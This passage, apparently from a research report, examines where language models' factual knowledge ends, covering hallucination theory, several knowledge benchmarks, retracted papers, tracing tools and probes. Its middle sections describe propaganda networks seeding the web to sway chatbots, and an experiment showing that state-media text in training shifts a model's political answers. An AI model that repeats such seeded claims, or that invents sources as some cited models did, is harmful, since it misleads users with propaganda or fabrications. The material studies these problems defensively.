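error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off. In the example, the floor is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − δ, or 18% − δ. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, it would drop to about 8% − δ, so the theorem is most informative for very large collections.

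One-off facts matter in this result because their number indicates how many other facts are missing from the data. The result doesn't imply that models get the one-off facts themselves wrong. The proof includes an ideal model that memorises every birthday it has seen, including those it saw only once, and guesses the others. Its error rate is also about 20%, and every error concerns someone missing from the data. Real models also forget or fail to recall many of the rare facts they have seen, so their error rates should be higher.

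The proof assumes that the answers follow no pattern. This is true of birthdays but not of native languages, which a model can often infer from nationality. The proof also assumes that questions arise in the same proportions as in the training data, so a genealogist who asks mostly about obscure people would see more errors than the floor suggests. Finally, it assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each fact has a single standard wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations if either of these last two conditions fails.

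The result also depends on δ being small. It usually is after pretraining, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the training text. Later training can change this. A model can avoid the floor entirely by declining to answer questions about people who don't appear in its training data, though the usual grading methods discourage this. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

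The theorem also may not apply when a model can search the web. The proof assumes the model has no information about people missing from its training data, but a web page can supply that information. If the search finds nothing, the model again has to guess or abstain.

### Testing models subject by subject

Document counts predict where errors are likely, but measuring a particular model's performance requires a test. AA-Omniscience, the 6,000-question test described in the first section, is the most useful one for measuring performance by subject. An automated system built on GPT-5 writes the questions from textbooks, official documents and similar sources, then removes easy or ambiguous ones. Answering one of them requires giving the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Fewer than 2% of the questions have answers that first became public in 2025, so wrong answers are mostly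 due to thin coverage or poor recall, and rarely to an early training cutoff.

Besides the main score of right answers minus wrong ones, Jackson and colleagues report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore got about 49% of all questions wrong and Grok 4 about 39%, so their main scores would be about −10 and 0 despite equal accuracy.

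Model rankings also changed between subjects, both at the top and lower down. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th of 36 overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. An engineer choosing a model from the overall ranking could easily have overlooked it.

These results can't show whether models know more about medicine than about law. The test makers chose questions that were difficult for current models, so a low score in one domain could mean that its questions were harder. They also scaled scores separately within each domain. The comparison is therefore useful for choosing a model for a particular subject, but much less useful for deciding which subjects to trust a model on.

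Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that existing tests conceal how models perform on rare knowledge. Even a score for a single topic can conceal this if most of the questions are about well-known facts. A knowledge map would be more useful if it reported accuracy on common and rare facts separately within each subject.

### Have larger models closed the gap?

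Kandpal and colleagues expected larger models to improve only slowly on rare facts. BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the model's size. They extended the line to estimate how large a model would have to be to compete with people or with a system trained specifically for such questions. Their estimates ranged from a quadrillion to more than a quintillion parameters. A quintillion is almost six million times the number of parameters in the largest BLOOM.

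That forecast now looks too pessimistic. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models without search on 1,000 questions, most of them about obscure facts, such as how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55% right. Google hasn't published the model's size, but it almost certainly has far fewer than a quadrillion parameters. The two studies used different questions, so this isn't a direct test of the forecast. The forecast was based only on model size, but developers have also changed what they train on and how.

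The questions come from OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions from late 2024. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates, since 119 of the questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They also balanced the topics and types of answer, corrected errors, and dropped questions that several leading models had all answered correctly. The table shows results for three developers' models, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the published figures:

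| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.2% | 32.0% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 66.1% |

The smaller versions of each model got far fewer of these facts right. Developers don't publish the sizes of these models, but Jackson and colleagues found the same link between size and accuracy among open models, whose sizes are public. A company that tests the largest model in a family and then switches to a cheaper one therefore needs a new knowledge map.

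Larger models weren't always better at avoiding wrong answers. GPT-5 Mini gave about half as many wrong answers as GPT-5 because it attempted far fewer questions. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 36% of the questions, but when it answered, it was right about as often as GPT-5.

The ranking also depends on the scoring. Haas and colleagues rank models by the harmonic mean of the share of all questions a model gets right and the share of attempted questions it gets right. Claude Opus 4 ranks seventh on this measure, but would rank fourth if they subtracted wrong answers from right ones, as AA-Omniscience does.

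With search, models scored almost perfectly on these questions, so the facts are easy enough to find. But the test may underestimate the gaps in models' own knowledge. To respect publishers' wishes, Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages. The training data probably has some of its thinnest coverage of those websites.

More recent results suggest that the strongest models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% to 68% within a year, even though the questions got harder. But Calderon and colleagues found that even Gemini 3 Pro was much worse at recalling facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages than from popular ones.

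### Countries and languages

Coverage of a country can be thin even for events that were major news there. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 17,370 English questions about notable events in 22 countries and the world as a whole from 2015 to April 2025, along with 6,076 translations into local languages. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the questions from news articles and other sources linked from Wikipedia pages that list a country's notable events in a given year. It also marked the answers, and agreed with a human marker 88.5% of the time on a sample of 200.

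Twelve countries were at least 20 percentage points behind the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. The models' cutoffs explain little of this. On events before 2023, which all the models' training data should cover, nine countries were still at least 20 points behind, and the largest gap was 40.

Accuracy on those older events had a rank correlation of 0.73 with a country's GDP but only 0.15 with its population. Rich countries probably produce more online text about themselves, so GDP may be another rough proxy for coverage. The study didn't count training documents, so it can't confirm this explanation.

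Some of the country figures rest on very few questions. The test has 2,240 English questions about British events before 2023, but only 31 about events in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. With 31 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The British questions may also be harder on average, because a list of thousands of events must include many minor ones, while the short Congolese list may include only the most important. If so, the real gap in accuracy is wider than the measured one.

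Accuracy usually depended more on which country a question was about than on whether it was translated. In 10 of the 16 countries with translated questions, average accuracy changed by less than 3 points. The exceptions included Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea, where accuracy dropped sharply when the questions were in Amharic and Tok Pisin. DeepSeek-V3 translated the questions, so poor translations may explain part of the drop. Qwen2-72B lost the most accuracy outside English, mainly because it refused more often, which doesn't prove that it knew less.

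A newer model can improve overall without improving much on older events. GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o on the whole test, but only 2 points higher on events before 2023. Most of its advantage came from more recent training data. The models in this test are all older than today's best, but *INCLUDE-2.0* found that frontier models still had a regional gap in 2026.

### Which country's law does a model know?

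A single score for a professional field can hide these regional gaps. All the questions in AA-Omniscience are in English, and many of its sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries. One question is which county contained a farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. Another requires naming a 2020 decision on contract damages by the Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries.

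A lawyer in Jakarta or Addis Ababa could therefore learn very little from Claude 4.1 Opus's lead on law in November 2025. Given the gaps Almeida and colleagues found for news, the model probably knew less Ethiopian law than American law, but its law score doesn't measure the difference. Health questions have a similar problem, because treatment guidelines and medicine names vary between countries.

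A law firm could measure the difference with its own questions. With 100 questions per country, the difference between 70% and 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 20-point gap would be clear, but a 5-point gap could easily be chance. Each country's set should have a similar mix of questions on statutes, court decisions and procedure, and lawyers in each country should check that the sets are about equally hard. Otherwise the firm might mistake harder questions for a gap in the model's knowledge.

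### How much of the error does coverage explain?

In the older open models, coverage explains a large part of the difference in accuracy between groups of questions. The retraining experiment shows that coverage causes at least some of that difference. *CoLoTa* (2025) cites other studies that also found weaker recall of rare facts. For closed models, nobody outside the developers can calculate what share of errors coverage explains, but the results by page views, country and source fit the same pattern.

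Coverage is much more useful for judging how far to trust a model on a subject in general than for deciding whether to believe a particular answer. The largest BLOOM model still got nearly 45% of questions wrong when there were about 10,000 relevant documents, and it got a quarter right when there were only about 10.

Models also fail to recall facts that their training data covers, as Calderon and colleagues found with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes questions about facts that many users care about, all of which have answers in Wikipedia. It includes only questions that models found difficult, so a low score wouldn't show how common the problem is. But the questions are a good source of facts that a model has probably seen and still gets wrong.

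Common misconceptions are a different problem, because more coverage can make them worse. Outdated facts also cause this kind of problem. A count of documents mentioning both the Great Wall of China and the Moon would be high, but it would include pages claiming that the wall is visible from the Moon as well as pages denying it. Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces some misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

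Some wrong answers have little to do with coverage. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered two or three, when the correct answer is one. Models process text in pieces that are often longer than a letter, so more documents about DeepSeek would probably not have helped. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, got it right.

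A tester can use document counts or page views to decide which subjects need the most questions. Well-covered subjects still need some questions about popular misconceptions and facts that have changed, because a high count doesn't show whether a subject has either.

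## Where can neither the model nor its sources be checked?

A model trained on a great deal of text about a subject can still be a poor source, because nobody knows the answer or because the text is unreliable. No search will reveal why a bakery closed in 1931 if no record survives. False claims about the war in Ukraine are easy to find online, but it is hard to work out who made them first and on what evidence.

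### Questions with no checkable answer

What a system can usefully reply depends on who could find the answer, and when:

| Kind of question | Example | What could settle it | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fact | Does my neighbour have diabetes? | Only the neighbour or her doctor | Decline to guess |
| Unpublished record | How did each councillor vote in 1974, if the minutes exist only on paper? | A visit to the archive | Suggest where the minutes might be |
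| Open scientific question | What is dark matter made of? | Further research | Give the main theories and the evidence for each |
| Future event | Who will win next year's election? | Waiting | Give a probability and the date of the information behind it |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | The list of winners | Correct the premise |
| Thing that doesn't exist | What does "entermolecule chemistry" mean? | Nothing conclusive, but a wide search that finds no trace is strong evidence | Explain that there seems to be no such term |

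Private facts and lost records are hard to use in a test because the tester usually has no answer key and can't tell a lucky guess from knowledge. Things that don't exist are much easier to use, since almost any detail a model gives about them is wrong, so researchers invent them, as Meng and colleagues did for Know2Guess.

### How models respond to invented terms

For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 36,901 terms and 25,510 names of events, places and creative works. To make the terms, a program cut up words from real medical, scientific and legal vocabulary and joined the pieces. It combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to give "entermolecule chemistry". To make the names, it combined a common pattern with a rarer phrase, such as "Methods in" with "Intelligent Human" to name a conference that never took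 place. The researchers discarded anything that appeared in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

They tested six small open models on the full set and 15 others on parts of it. The questions asked whether the thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. Any reply that didn't abstain counted as a hallucination. Here are some results for about 1,000 of the invented terms:

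| Model | Said it existed | Gave a meaning | Gave a date | Gave a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |

GPT-OSS almost always answered no when asked directly whether an invented term existed, but it gave definitions for more than half of these terms. A system could therefore catch many of these errors by first asking the model whether a thing exists. This would work less well for names, since Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 29% of the invented names as real.

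Larger and more specialised models were not reliably safer. Llama 3 70B gave meanings for 51% of the terms, about twice as many as the 8B version. A legal model hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it was built from. Medical training improved one model but worsened another.

The models' abstentions took five forms: an admission of uncertainty, a suggestion that the user had mistyped the name of something else, a request for context, a guess based on the parts of the name, or a refusal to give the requested detail that still implied the thing existed. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 contained specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those 23 included false information.

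The scoring is a little harsh on questions about meaning. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, and a model that sensibly defined the term as skin inflammation caused by it would have counted as hallucinating. Harsh scoring can't explain the dates and places that models made up. Some of the terms may also exist in text outside Dolma, which ends in 2023.

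The models' abstention rates on invented things correlated fairly strongly with their rates on rare real things (0.76) and much less with their rates on common ones (0.32). Invented names are therefore an easy way to estimate how often a model will abstain on obscure subjects. But the models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so a test needs to include common real things too.

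Jung and Gonen note that web search often helps, probably because a search for an invented term finds nothing. An obscure real subject is riskier because a search may find only a few bad pages.

### Data voids and seeded text

A data void is a subject with few reliable pages, so whoever writes about it supplies most of what a search or a training set contains on it. Some voids are accidental, but people can also exploit them by publishing text for chatbots to pick up, a practice researchers call "LLM grooming".

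The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each from two countries, and 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Only 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of these, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 from questions the researchers had written to match obscure Pravda stories. None came from the three questions about claims that reputable media had widely debunked. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its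 questions and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

They conclude that gaps in reliable coverage, or data voids, explain the results better than manipulation does. Their figures are evidence against the idea that seeding has corrupted chatbots' answers in general, but don't rule out deliberate seeding on obscure subjects, because a propagandist would be most likely to succeed by filling a void. NewsGuard's argument, as set out in Lawfare, also relies on data voids, so the two sides mostly disagree about how common the problem is and how much of it is deliberate.

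Newer audits haven't settled this. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning their origin. In July, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the false claims about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

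The audits used different claims and different definitions of failure, so these rates don't form a trend. Half of the questions in the NPR test assumed that the false claim was true, and ordinary users may ask such questions less often. In the same test, the chatbots challenged false claims more often than the first page of search engine results did.

### Does the text work through training or through search?

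Most of these audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so they can't show whether a false claim came from the model's parameters or from a page it had retrieved. The difference matters because a developer can block a bad site from search immediately, but may have to retrain the model to remove the site's influence.

The best evidence for an effect through training concerns state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training dataset matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. They then trained an older open model, Llama-2-13b, on more of this text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable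 to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

That experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, though documents concentrated at the end of training may have more effect than the same documents scattered through trillions of tokens. It also measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were false.

Voids in training data can also grow when good publishers block web crawlers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much state media appears in FineWeb, a large open web dataset. Among the state-media pages in its English crawls, the share from government-controlled outlets, rather than independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The jump since 2024 was mainly due to independent outlets blocking crawlers. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every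 year, but labels from 2022 give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so most subjects in English have plenty of other sources. The share is much higher in some smaller languages, such as Uyghur, where state outlets supplied 17.8% of pages and more than half of those came from controlled outlets. A knowledge map for Uyghur should record who wrote the available text as well as how much there is.

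Developers can filter out known propaganda. For example, TildeOpen's training data excludes the Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions. However, filtering by domain won't catch the same claims on other sites.

### Why forty copies can outweigh three good sources

Suppose a town's bridge opened in 1921. A tourist website gives the year as 1912 by mistake, and 39 other sites copy it. Three pages give the correct year, each based on a different record from the time.

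Every copy counts in training, even when pages share an origin, so a model that matched this text exactly would give 1912 a probability of 40/43, or 93%.

The evidence really points the other way. Suppose that 1912 and 1921 are the only candidates and equally likely at the start, and that an independent source gives the right year 80% of the time. Each such source then multiplies the odds in favour of its year by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If someone wrongly treats all 43 pages as independent, the odds in favour of 1912 are

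4⁴⁰ / 4³ = 4³⁷ to 1

which is practically certain. If the 40 copies count as one source, the odds in favour of 1921 are

4³ / 4¹ = 16 to 1

or a probability of 94%.

Removing duplicates solves only part of this problem. FineWeb removes them within each crawl but not between crawls. Li and colleagues calculate that doing both would cut their 118 million state-media articles to 58 million, but rewritten or translated copies would survive. Systems that search the web have the same problem. *DataRecycle* (2026), which describes a tool for collecting figures from web pages, acknowledges that removing repeated paragraphs doesn't identify sources that depend on one another. It suggests grouping those sources before weighting them.

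Propaganda networks create many such copies. The Pravda sites republish material from state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own, NewsGuard told Axios (*Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). The German edition has published more than 800,000 articles in three years, and a journalist at the broadcaster NDR found that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 queries in NDR's test, which suggests that this volume has had a limited effect on citations.

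Language models make it easier to produce pages that seem to support one another. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* describes leaked plans by a sanctioned Russian company for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, along with sites that imitate Wikipedia. An expert quoted in the article says the approach is to flood search results with pages that refer to one another. The plans don't show how many of the pages went online or whether any chatbot used them.

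Fake authority can make unreliable claims seem trustworthy. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to promote an invented research institute. RBC-Ukraine's *Російський слід у ChatGPT* reports that 34 of the 36 papers examined on the institute's website were copies of real academic work under other scholars' names. Someone who checked a few of those papers for accuracy might well have trusted the institute's invented "sovereignty index", which praised Russia and criticised Western countries.

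### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers that turn out to have serious problems, but copies of the original text stay in circulation. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, an open collection of academic papers for training language models, contains about 12,229 of 38,422 retracted papers, or nearly a third. A retracted paper isn't always wrong, since a plagiarised finding can be true. Among the retracted papers matched in peS2o, the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% and plagiarism for 11%.

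Other papers also keep repeating retracted findings. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, 212 were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of those citations may have been warnings, but the rest give a model more text that presents the finding as sound.

Models are poor at recognizing retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. GPT-OSS-120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. Journals had retracted all 161 at least nine months before the models' cutoffs.

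The models had learned something about these retractions, because all three identified the same 14 papers, and chance would have produced an overlap of about one at most. The test may understate what they had learned, since many replies said only that the title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction. When a model did identify a retraction, it usually got the details wrong. False alarms were rare, but in some of them the model invented an entire retraction notice.

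Commercial chatbots have also used retracted work without warning users. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked chatbots 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek only one.

This should be one of the easier problems to fix. OpenAlex, a public database of research, correctly flagged 392 of the 397 papers in the random sample as retracted. A system that looked up every paper there before citing it would avoid most of these errors, regardless of what the model had learned. It would need another check to catch answers that repeat a retracted finding without citing the paper.

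### What tracing tools can show

When a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search the data for the source of a claim. The best-known tool for this is OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which searches the training data of Ai2's open models. It finds long stretches of a model's output that appear there word for word, then ranks the documents containing them by relevance.

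For the bridge, such a tool could return the pages that give the date as 1912. A reader might notice that they all use the same sentence, a good reason to doubt it. The tool could also show that a claim comes mainly from a retracted paper or a propaganda site.

When an exact-match search of the training data finds nothing, that doesn't prove the model made a claim up, because the data may contain the claim in other words or another language. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness in code. After variables were renamed, OLMoTrace worked well on very short passages but did much worse than a competing method on passages longer than 15 tokens.

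A match doesn't prove that a document caused the answer either. The model might have learned the date from another page, or inferred it from several. To test the effect of one document, a researcher would have to retrain the model without it and compare the answers. Even that can mislead when there are copies. Deleting any one of the 40 pages would probably leave the answer at 1912, even if the model had learned the date from those pages. Researchers would have to delete the whole group, much as Kandpal and colleagues did when they removed every relevant document for a question.

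Outsiders can still test closed models for memorised text. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, and the models completed 3–10% of them correctly. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, but it doesn't show which pages they came from.

### When is it accurate to say that nobody can verify a claim?

Saying that nobody can verify something is a factual claim, and it needs a reason, such as that the only record burned or that no instrument can yet make the measurement. Failing to find a source isn't enough. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that he had seen a conspiracy theory whose only debunking was in Turkish. A system that searched only in English would have missed it, and should make the much weaker claim that it found no reliable source.

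ChatGPT gave a good answer in the NPR test when asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. It said the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. The user learns why the figure is doubtful without being led to think that the truth is unknowable.

Saying that reports conflict can mislead when the evidence is one-sided. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and all of them corrected the premise. Calling responsibility disputed would have been literally true, since Russia disputed it, but it would have made a settled matter look open. Alyukov and colleagues found this fault in about a third of the 30 answers that cited Pravda sites without supporting the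 sites' claims.

A caveat can also come too late in an answer. When asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

Evidence can settle only part of some disputes. It can show who controls Crimea and which government most countries recognise there, but who ought to govern it is partly a moral and political question. A system that calls the whole subject unverifiable withholds facts that the user could easily check, while one that relies on a single country's media may present that country's position as fact. Li and colleagues found that when models answered questions about territorial disputes using a country's state media, their answers shifted toward that country's claims. The effect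 was strongest for articles in English, which governments mostly write for readers abroad.

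## Can a model tell where its own knowledge ends?

Tests of coverage and cutoffs need questions with known answers, but a system answering a new question has no answer key. It has to rely on signs from the model, such as whether repeated answers agree or how much confidence the model expresses. Many of these signs help predict errors, but they miss confident mistakes, and different methods often disagree about which questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

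### Four ways to check a single question

The easiest check is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Suppose a system asks a model ten times who founded a small-town newspaper, and the model answers Ruiz six times, Keller three times and Osei once. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, measure agreement as the share of attempts that give the most common answer, which here is 6/10, or 0.6. Another common measure, entropy, also reflects how the other answers are spread:

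entropy = −Σ p ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

Ten identical answers would give an entropy of 0, and ten different answers would give 2.30. The system has to treat "3 July" and "July 3rd" as the same answer, or it will overestimate the disagreement.

To estimate the chance that Ruiz is right, a tester needs earlier questions with known answers and the same agreement of 0.6. If the most common answer was right for 45 out of 100 of them, the system should put its confidence in Ruiz at about 45%, not 60%.

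Agreement among a model's repeated answers doesn't reveal a mistake that the model has learned well. If 40 of the 43 web pages about the town bridge wrongly give 1912, a model that matched those pages would answer 1912 about nine times in ten.

An easier check is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, or to show it its own answer and ask whether that answer is right. This works on any model, including closed ones. But in a comparison by Wang and Lu, a method of this kind flagged only 16% of the unanswerable questions in the dataset from Amayuelas and colleagues. The models in that comparison were small and are now old.

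Developers can also train a model to estimate whether it knows an answer. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right. To make the training examples, they sampled many answers to each question and marked each one right or wrong. The predictions were good on questions like those in training, but less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

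A probe learns from similar examples, marked right or wrong, to predict whether the model's answer will be right, and it leaves the model unchanged. Once trained, it adds almost no computation, but outsiders can use one only on open models. It may also learn a shortcut, such as that the model usually gets questions about small towns wrong, without detecting anything about the particular fact.

### What happens inside a model when a name is unfamiliar?

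Probes show that activations contain information about a model's knowledge, but not whether the model uses that information. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a mechanism in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at any time.

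The researchers asked the base model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and left out the rest. They calculated a separation score for each feature. For example, a feature active on 85% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.80 for detecting unknown entities.

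Some features separated the two groups well for all four types of entity, and the best ones were in the middle layers. One responds to well-known names such as "12 Angry Men", and another to slightly altered names such as "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan". The features also behaved as expected on 283 song titles released after the models' cutoff.

To test whether these features affect refusals, the researchers changed them in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

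The artificial boost was about twice the size of the model's normal activations in those layers, so the experiment shows what the feature can do but is weaker evidence of how much it does in ordinary use. In another test, the researchers altered the model's parameters so that no part of it could write to the unknown-entity feature. Refusals dropped sharply, which is good evidence that this small model normally relies on the feature when it declines to answer.

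The features came from the base model, before Google trained it to refuse. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected refusals to a signal that was already there. The unknown-entity feature also reduces attention to the name in later parts of the model, which need that attention to retrieve facts about the entity.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Features tied to its assistant role activate features that represent being unable to answer, so the model declines by default. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress that default. By directly changing the features for known and unknown answers, the researchers could make Claude answer as though it had information it lacked, or decline when it had the answer.

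A familiar name can suppress a model's default of declining to answer, even when the model doesn't know the particular fact. In one case, Claude recognised a researcher's name and named a paper that the researcher hadn't written. Recognising the name was apparently enough to suppress the default, without any check on whether Claude could name one of the researcher's papers. Kandpal and colleagues found the same weakness in counting training documents by subject alone, since those documents may not contain the particular fact.

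The causal evidence is strongest for the smallest Gemma model. Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B. The work on Claude covers selected prompts where the tracing method gave a clear picture, and the researchers say it failed on many others. Newer models may also decline to answer for other reasons, because developers have trained them much more heavily to abstain.

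### Can a model judge facts it has never seen?

Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 models, so Ye and colleagues could compare facts that were in the data with facts that couldn't have been. For the seen facts, another language model wrote multiple-choice questions from web pages and academic papers in the data. The questions on unseen facts are about events after 25 March 2025. To remove questions that a model could answer from older knowledge, the researchers first asked three OLMo 2 models each question 11 times in open-ended form, and dropped any that a model got right even once.

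These results are for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. In the self-check, the model judged whether its own answer was right. The last column shows what it would have scored by giving the same verdict every time.

| Questions | Right answers | Average agreement among samples | Correct self-checks | Best score from one fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, academic | 83% | 95% | 84% | 83% |
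| Seen, web | 80% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Unseen, news quiz | 44% | 79% | 55% | 56% |
| Unseen, current events | 44% | 80% | 53% | 56% |

Agreement between the model's attempts was lower on unseen facts, so it helps somewhat in identifying them. But the model still picked the same option in about 80% of its attempts when fewer than half of its answers were right. A system that treated 80% agreement as 80% confidence would badly overrate these answers.

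Ye and colleagues interpret the fall in correct self-checks as a collapse in the model's ability to judge its own answers on questions outside its training data. The last column casts doubt on this, because the model would have scored about as well on seen questions by approving every answer. The 84% therefore isn't strong evidence that the model could judge its answers to begin with. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't account for the balance of right and wrong answers.

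The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, shows the same problem in reverse. It got 76% of the academic questions right, but only 28% of its self-checks on them were correct. On current events, 66% of its self-checks were correct. These figures fit better with a model that rejected almost all its own answers than with overconfidence, which is how Ye and colleagues describe the result. Rejecting every answer would have scored 24% on the academic questions and 67% on current events.

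Step-by-step reasoning didn't help on unseen facts. It raised the average probability the smallest model gave its answers to the news quiz from 28% to 53%, while the model's accuracy fell from 34% to 32%. The largest model's self-checks got slightly worse, at 49% and 50%.

The study also compares entities that appear often in the training data with those that appear exactly once. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 87% of questions about the common entities correctly and 54% of those about the rare ones. A probe on the rare ones scored 84%, and the researchers conclude that the model has stored rare facts that it doesn't give in its answers. Calderon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by other means. This comparison doesn't establish that conclusion, because the probe score measures how well activations separate right answers from wrong ones, not the share of facts the model has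 stored. The study's researchers rely mainly on rankings and warn that their measures aren't directly comparable.

The probe result is still useful because it suggests that a system could catch many errors on rare facts by reading the activations, though it would be less dependable on new events. For the largest model, probes on unseen questions scored about 51%, roughly the same as guessing. With five worked examples in the prompt, the score rose to 70% on current events but only 53% on the news quiz.

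### Do models know more than they claim?

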